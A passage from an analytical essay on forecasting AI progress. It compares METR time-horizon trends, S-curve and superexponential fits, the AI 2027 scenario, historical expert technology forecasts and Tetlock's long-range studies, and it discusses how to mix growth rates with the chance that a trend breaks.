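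As an explanation, Ge and colleagues suggest that a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and an improvement from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. Their fit puts the inflection for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, grows rapidly until the last inflection and then flattens. A series of breakthroughs can therefore look like one exponential for as long as new breakthroughs arrive. Popper thought nobody could answer questions like whether another breakthrough will arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave this one to people who know the field better.

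Later models soon contradicted the simple S-curve. This curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. If the inflection came in spring or summer 2025, when METR's original estimates for the leading models ranged from 94 to 138 minutes, the ceiling would be three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its error range was wide enough to include that ceiling. Sixteen days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, which scored 12 hours. That score came from the enlarged set of tasks, but the new tasks had raised no other model's horizon by more than 55%, far too little to explain the gap.

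The version with two S-curves is harder to rule out because it gives about the same forecasts as METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026, when it flattens. Both forecasts were too low. Even starting from Opus 4.5, the seven-month rate would have given a forecast of only about seven hours for February.

METR objects to S-curves because the data show no slowdown, so tiny changes in the early points can produce very different ceilings, as in Wagenvoort's simulations.

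### Alexander's default for a trend nobody understands

Scott Alexander uses the paper as his prime example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that it will do so about now. His other examples are United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising, and official forecasts that repeatedly showed growth in solar installation stopping. In each case the forecasters correctly assumed that the trend had a limit but misjudged when it would matter.

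Alexander chose cases in which people predicted the end of a trend too early, so his examples can't show how often that happens. Processor clock speeds and world population growth both slowed while some forecasters were still extending the old curve. His example of a real S-curve, the airspeed record, fits Ge and colleagues' model rather well. Jets replaced propellers, and each technology reached its limit, until nobody had a good enough reason to pay for the next one.

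He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For anyone who treats AI as a complete mystery, he recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that is $a$ years old survives another $s$ years with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+s}.$$

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019. With $a = 7$, the trend has an even chance of lasting seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. This is a useful answer to someone who is sure that growth is about to stop but can't say why. But the result depends on what counts as the trend. The fast growth since 2024 is only about two years old, so the rule gives it an even chance of ending within two more years.

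### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fitted four curves to METR's results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. All four curves fitted the existing results about equally well. The table shows when each would reach a horizon of 125 years, a level associated with AI that could fully automate programming.

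| How ability grows | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | – |

Each range is calculated assuming its curve is right, so a forecaster who doesn't know the shape has to allow for all four. The reanalysis also included a curve like von Foerster's, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The data didn't move the estimated date from where the analyst's starting assumptions had put it.

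A METR researcher replied that most of the curves would fit badly if the analysis included models back to 2019. The analyst then added the earlier models and found much the same result, except that the record had a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

Estimates of 80% horizons also differed. Tasks that take people the same time can vary greatly in difficulty for a model, and the hard ones lower its success rate on a randomly chosen task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while the reanalysis put it at less than one minute. METR's researchers replied that their simpler curve already accounts for much of this variation, and a statistician who works with them got figures higher than METR's. This disagreement is awkward because most employers would want higher reliability.

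*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later study, allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The study did not test whether METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

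*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in the models. That can't explain the growth from five hours to 12, which is outside the range.

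### Hours or index points

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. On this scale, progress looks like a straight line. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

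The two graphs show the same progress, one as a straight line in ECI points and the other as an exponential in hours, so their different shapes are not conflicting evidence about whether AI is taking off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's figure for 50% horizons since 2023 is 131 days.

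The choice of unit still affects which steps look large. The horizon grew by 210 minutes, or 5.9 doublings, between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 500 minutes, or 1.7 doublings, between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The later step was more than twice as large in minutes but less than a third as large in doublings. Hours are the natural unit for someone who pays for work by the hour, but they are a less natural measure of ability, because people often need far longer for a problem that is only somewhat harder.

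Whether the trend is levelling off also depends on the unit. Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve puts a ceiling on task length in minutes, while the reanalysis applies its S-curve to an ability scale that tracks the logarithm of minutes. If ability rose by a little less each year, that scale would show a slowdown, but task length could still grow by more hours each year than the year before.

A steady slope in an index makes a trend break easier to see. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, growth on Anthropic's version of the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research. If the five-point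 rule still held, growth at twice the old rate would halve the doubling time.

The evidence for this break is hard to judge from outside. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

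### METR's own list of limits

One of the main authors of the 2025 paper set out the measure's limitations in a note that METR published in January 2026. He thought people were overstating its precision and drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. His main points were:

- The error ranges are real. Historically they have been about a factor of two in each direction, and they have widened as the tasks ran out. He had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
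- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.
- The tasks are tidier than most jobs. They need no knowledge of an existing project, and a program can score them. Developers can also train models on tasks of this type, so the scores may flatter the models.
- A 50% horizon doesn't show what people can safely delegate. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.
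- Very long horizons are hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and none of METR's tasks do.

He still defended the slope because the tasks cover a ten-thousandfold range of lengths, so errors in individual times barely affect the long-run rate. But he passed on a colleague's concern that METR had estimated, not measured, the lengths of most of the longest tasks, and that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

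In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. If the rates are similar, an area with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work, which is a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that apply METR's logistic curve to those shares, using a typical length for each group of tasks.

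| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely changed, because success on long tasks improved while the curve became flatter. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures are well below the task lengths measured. Staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

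Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon is also 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google, and argues that the gap is growing. It does seem to be growing on the 80% measure. A forecaster using the 50% measure would find that performance on real work is far behind the benchmark but improving at a similar rate.

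Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes explosive. According to Naam, its chart showed that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the project later called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

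To get such long horizons so soon, the scenario needed *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. According to METR's note, there is a good argument for expecting this eventually. An AI that could do any intellectual task a person can would have an unlimited horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches.

The difficulty is in choosing how fast the doublings shrink. Suppose the first takes four months and each one after it takes a tenth less time. Then $n$ doublings take

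$$40\,(1 - 0.9^{n}) \text{ months}.$$

Ten doublings take 26 months, 20 take 35 and 30 take 38. The total never reaches 40 months, no matter how many doublings the forecaster requires. Going from ten doublings to 30 makes the required horizon a million times longer but adds only a year, so a forecaster using this model can get an early date almost regardless of what AI must be able to do.

A small change in how quickly the doublings get shorter matters much more. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 20 of them take 51 months instead of 35. If they all take equally long, the total is 80 months, and if each takes 5% longer than the last, it is 132. METR's note criticizes the AI Futures Project's timelines model for this sensitivity. Changing the setting that controls how the difficulty of doublings grows can move the model's forecast for the first fully automated programmer from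 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what the setting should be.

Early results fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the forum thread on GPT-5, one reader noted that the scenario's superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. Another pointed out that in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench, the set of software problems, rose from about 64% to 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual best score was then 75%. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, so models reached that level about a year after the scenario came out, rather than the nine months it projected.

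The *AI 2027* team first judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in its own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%, which matches the delay in reaching four-hour tasks. At 65%, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, ending in mid-2029, while at 75% they would stretch to 44, ending in late 2028. But *AI 2027* expects most of its progress near the end, when AI speeds up its own development, so keeping up 75% of the pace in the early part is weak evidence that the later acceleration will follow.

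According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote after METR's report on Anthropic that it seemed "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered a twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at the length of real tasks in the same month and found the scenario's forecast more than 100 times too high. All three can cite accurate figures because the scenario made claims about several quantities, which have not moved together.

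Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns against both plans that assume this will take longer and plans that fail if it does.

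## Expert panels compared with trend lines

Kokotajlo, Naam and Mowshowitz had all seen METR's record and still disagreed about 2027, because each added his own view of what the record leaves out. We can partly check whether such informed judgement improves on simply extending the trend line, because experts have published long-range technology forecasts since the 1960s and many of the forecast dates have passed.

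### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

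The highest ratings went to cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The lowest went to nuclear explosives for mining, cheap missile defence, and both short-term (hours or days) and long-term (months or years) human hibernation.

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, while no more than about half were correct in any other field. He attributes the difference to steadily rising capabilities and falling costs in computers and communication, both already under way in 1967. Cheaper components let more people experiment, which led to further improvements and kept the trend going. If he is right, Kahn and Wiener did best where a trend line could have guided them.

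The explanation is plausible, but Albright found it after seeing the scores, and it rests on one field out of nine. Aircraft had also been getting faster for sixty years by 1967, yet Bell Labs' summary of the study lists aerospace among the fields that scored 50% or less. Evidently, accurate forecasts required a trend that would continue as well as one that was visible, and nobody could tell from the 1967 graphs which trends would continue.

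Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, accepted Albright's scoring and asked how sure Kahn and Wiener had been. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener said they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance. At those odds, at least 83 of the hundred should have come true on average, but only 45 did.

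Kahn and Wiener wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer covers the broad scenarios that fill most of the book, which Kahn and Wiener called "surprise-free" projections. They warned that such a projection could be the most likely single future and still have less than a 1% chance of happening. They also thought that large aggregates are easier to project than unique events, but their list consists mostly of events. One of these, human hibernation, had no series of measurements to extend.

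### Why old forecasts teach so little

A score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Nobody in 1967 polled other informed people about the same hundred items. A panel that had listed only very likely developments would also have scored higher without knowing more.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence and concluded that most old forecasts don't provide it. Many are too vague to score. Whether a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 was right depends on what counts as reliable. But a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 can be checked, and it was about 4% too high.

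Few forecasters gave probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Most studies also lack a baseline for comparison, such as a straight extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their work. Muehlhauser found no large study of varied forecasts ten or more years ahead that avoided these problems.

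Studies that compare forecasting methods tend to favour quantitative ones. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had shorter lead times. However, the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Drexler's forecast of assemblers will fit this pattern if he turns out to be right about them, since his date of 2015 was wrong.

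Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. She counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the lead time, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, formal models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%.

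The gap in Mullins's comparison between trend analysis (48%) and expert forecasts (16%) reflects two source documents as much as the two methods. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA document. Without the NASA document, the success rate for trend analysis falls to about 37%, the same as for models.

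Her scoring rule also makes it hard to see how accuracy changes over longer time spans. Success rates were about the same for forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and longer, but the rule counts a 30-year forecast as a success even if it misses by nine years. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He objects that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which gives odd results for many of them.

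Researchers also disagree about whether long-term forecasts beat chance. In a note to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney quotes Fye and colleagues as finding that such forecasts "have a worse success rate than a random guess", whereas Mullins found that they do better than a random guess. Muehlhauser isn't convinced by either study's definition of a random guess.

### Judgement over 25 years

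The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and requiring probabilities. In his early results, expert accuracy fell towards chance but stayed above it, as Muehlhauser and Tarsney point out. These results nevertheless led to the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance within about five years.

Some of Tetlock's questions had much later deadlines. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change.

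Tetlock and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which for a single forecast is

$$(f - x)^2,$$

where $f$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, so its average score equals the share of events that happened. Over 25 years that share was 5 of 42 for nuclear weapons, which gives a score of 0.12. The other rule assigns every country that same 12% chance, which gives 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.105. No forecaster could really have used the second rule, because it needs the final tally in advance.

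Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. They also scored better than generalists on average over all periods, 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how well forecasters distinguished countries that tested a weapon within 25 years from those that didn't. In about 97% of pairs with one country of each kind, specialists had given the higher probability to the country that tested a weapon, compared with 89% for generalists.

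On border questions, specialists did no better than non-specialists, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. Apparently, little of what they knew helped them predict which disputes would end in a change of territory.

These results are the best evidence that judgement can add something to a base rate when forecasting decades ahead. A trend in the number of nuclear powers couldn't have identified Pakistan and North Korea, but people who knew about their weapons programmes could. The samples are tiny, though, and Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They deliberately chose things that change slowly, which is close to the opposite of progress in AI.

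### Three panels on AI

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best AI score on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best score was then 6.9%. Steinhardt published the first results a year later.

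| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73% | 75% |
| Resisting images altered to fool the model | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast when he first saw it.

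Extrapolating the published trend would have given a slightly worse forecast than the panel's 13%. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, released the benchmark, they reported that increasing a model from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about $10^{35}$ parameters, which they called impractical. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50%, had 540 billion parameters. Extrapolating the trend to that size gives a score of about 10%.

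Minerva scored above the trend line because Google changed the method. Google trained the model further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers to each problem. With a single answer per problem, Minerva scored about 34%. The trend in model size was based on one way of building models, and that changed within about a year.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the tournament in which superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were specialists in AI or other risks. They forecast alone and then argued in teams. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert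 said 2030. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The institute later reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. On the four AI benchmarks that the institute could score, including MATH and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. Knowledge of the subject helped here, although both groups were much too cautious.

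In 2022, forecasters had no trend line to extend for the Olympiad, because no AI system had a meaningful score. The first useful data point came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems fell one mark short of gold. Without a series of scores, even people who think hard about AI trends had to guess. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, a researcher who generally expects smooth progress, gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky, who distrusts trend graphs, had said at least 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but a single event can't show which of them had the better method.

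There was a usable trend line to compare with the institute's more recent panel, which repeatedly surveys AI researchers, economists and other specialists. In 2026 the panel's median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR's figures had already reached 3.1 hours in May, and Naam's figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview would exceed the forecast.

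METR had published the doubling times by January 2026, so anyone could have worked out what the trend implied. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 gives these values for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 2.5 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.2 hours |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 23 hours |

The calculation is rough because these rates come from 50% horizons and METR changed its tasks after first measuring GPT-5. Still, it shows that the experts' median lay between the slow and middle lines, much nearer the slow one. The 3.4-hour figure would be right only if the horizon grew by just a tenth between May and December. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the horizon would reach about seven hours.

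The trend line did worse than the panel on MATH but better on time horizons when extended at recent rates. There was no trend line for the Olympiad. The records differed in quality. MATH had results from a few closely related models and no history, whereas METR had years of results from models built in different ways. Expert forecasts of energy costs fit this pattern, because the trend models that beat them had decades of prices to work with.

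### Dates that moved later

Forecasters have not always been too cautious. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, was that the first general AI system would arrive around 2070. By December 2024 that date had moved up to 2031, but by July 2026 it had slipped later, to October 2032. The site's date for "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions, was about 2026 in forecasts made in 2023 and has since slipped to August 2028.

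Some of this delay would occur even if forecasters had learned nothing. Suppose an event has the same chance $h$ of happening each year. The median wait is then about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

years, however long people have already waited. With a chance of 11% a year, the median is always a little over six years away, and the forecast date moves back by one year every year. Metaculus's date for general AI behaved almost exactly like this between December 2024 and July 2026. It would be wrong to call the earlier forecast a failure on this evidence, since a median of 2031 gives an even chance to later dates.

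Oddly, the date didn't move closer during a period when AI beat most forecasts of its test scores. The site's conditions explain part of this. Its general system must pass a demanding two-hour conversation test, assemble a complicated model car from its parts, and do well on written questions and programming. The weaker version requires a result in a particular chatbot contest that no longer takes place. Progress on MATH is little help in predicting robot assembly, and no help in predicting whether anyone will organise the contest again.

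In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts on when AI will outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. This is 18 years later than the Metaculus date, but the gap may reflect different definitions as much as different expectations. Neither definition corresponds to a point on a trend line.

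Forecasts of when machines will do human work have often been much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now helps to read many scans, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Both men knew the technology about as well as anyone. Kurzweil's predictions about how people would use computers were also less accurate than his confidence in faster hardware might suggest.

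### Do benchmarks follow trends while societies do not?

One explanation for these opposite errors is that trends predict benchmark scores but not social effects. Developers can aim directly at a benchmark, run it in hours and spend more until the score improves. A hospital that wants to use the same model has to deal with liability, old software and the parts of a radiologist's job that don't involve reading scans. The slowest of these can delay everything else. Results on OpenAI's internal tasks and Epoch AI's tests of real work both suggest that a high benchmark score overstates what a model can do in a job.

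The first half of this explanation overstates how predictable benchmark progress is. Steady trends such as METR's are the exception. MATH scores departed sharply from their early trend, the Olympiad had no trend to extend, and scores on many tests stay near zero and then climb to the maximum within a few years. Steinhardt's contest also included a benchmark on which progress was slower than forecasters expected.

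The second half seems wrong as stated, because some social quantities follow trends more closely than any benchmark does. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for well over a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Someone who had responded to every forecast of an automated economy since 1965 by extending that trend would have been more accurate than Simon. The solar and population cases don't fit a simple division either, since solar is a technology that became cheaper than forecasters expected and population is a social trend that did not continue.

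Panels may expect moderate change almost everywhere. They guess too low when a quantity is doubling every few months and too high when it has grown by 2% a year for generations. Extrapolating a long, consistent series corrects both mistakes, which is a reason to ask every panel for that extrapolation before asking for its opinion. The evidence is still thin because the AI cases are few and well known partly because the misses were large, and the forecast for the end of 2026 hasn't formally come due.

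A long run of good scores for the steady growth line is very weak evidence about how likely an economic transformation is. Tetlock's study shows a similar problem with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single war would have reversed the ranking. Until a transformation happens, a forecaster who extends 2% growth will likewise beat everyone who expects one, and will earn the same scores whether the yearly chance of a transformation is one in a thousand or one in fifty.

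## How to combine a trend with the chance that it breaks

Forecasting a date only by extending a trend line assumes that the trend has no chance of breaking, which hardly anyone believes about AI. Allowing for a break requires estimates that can't be read off the trend line, such as how often trends break and what companies and governments will do. Forecasters have several ways of making these estimates, and some planners try to manage without them.

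### Mixing two growth rates

Suppose a capability is four doublings away. It will arrive in 16 months if the doubling time is four months, and in 28 months if the doubling time is seven months. Those doubling times are roughly the recent and long-run rates for METR's time horizons. Averaging the two dates gives 22 months, which is a poor forecast because neither rate leads to an arrival then. A *mixture* keeps both possibilities and weights each by the forecaster's probability that its rate is right.

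To allow for a break, suppose the trend has a 20% chance of breaking each year. It then lasts $t$ years with probability $0.8^t$, which is about 0.74 for 16 months and 0.59 for 28 months. With a weight of $w$ on the faster rate, the chance that the capability arrives on trend within 28 months is

$$0.74w + 0.59(1-w).$$

| Weight on the four-month rate | Arrives at 16 months | Arrives by 28 months | Trend breaks first |
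|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 63% | 37% |
| 50% | 37% | 67% | 33% |
| 75% | 56% | 71% | 29% |

Tripling the weight on the faster rate triples the chance of arrival at 16 months but adds only about seven percentage points to the chance by 28 months. The chance by 28 months depends much more on the break rate. With equal weights, it falls from 83% to 40% when the trend's chance of breaking each year rises from 10% to 40%.

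The last column is not the chance that the capability never arrives. If a break halves the growth rate, the chance of arrival by 28 months rises from 67% to 76% with equal weights, because the faster trend would still reach the capability by then if it broke after the fourth month. A break can also speed up growth, which would bring the date forward. So a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a break also has to say what happens afterwards.

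The calculation treats each rate as exact. A fuller version would give a range for both dates, using an error formula like the one for solar prices. The weights would still be judgements, because AI has only one history and nobody can count how often the four-month rate turned out to be right.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used a mixture to forecast the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The mixture's three methods extrapolate time horizons, company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster chose their own weights for the methods.

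The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u$, the Automated Coder needs an uplift of $U$, and the doubling time is $T$, the wait is

$$T\log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which together give a wait of about 21 months. But the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while answers in a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. The wait is 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

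All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods are not independent. He chose the inputs for all of them, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share one forecast of computing power and better algorithms, so a mistake in that forecast would move all the dates together.

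The forecasters then adjusted the result for things the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%. An earlier model had given a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger system. Eli Lifland similarly adjusted that to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. This is some evidence that adjusting helps, but one case can't show how big the adjustment should be.

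### How often technology trends jump

The 20% break rate above is only an illustration. Counting breaks in other technologies could give a better number. The closest thing to such a count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

The researchers compared each new record with what the earlier rate of progress would have produced. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so it counts as a discontinuity of 95 years. They recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years *large*. They called a discontinuity *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand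 out.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the 14 large and robust discontinuities. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the development of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate would have. Some famous inventions produced no jump. For example, American deaths from syphilis were already falling before doctors used penicillin widely, and they fell fastest slightly before that.

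These counts don't give a break rate for AI. The researchers picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. They also counted only upward jumps, so a stall like the one in processor clock speeds would not appear.

A jump is also different from a trend break, since progress can leap ahead once and then continue at the old rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found at a glance that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one change came with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a forecaster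 who sees a jump should expect more fast progress.

The choice of curve affects the count too. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. On a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier warships better, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

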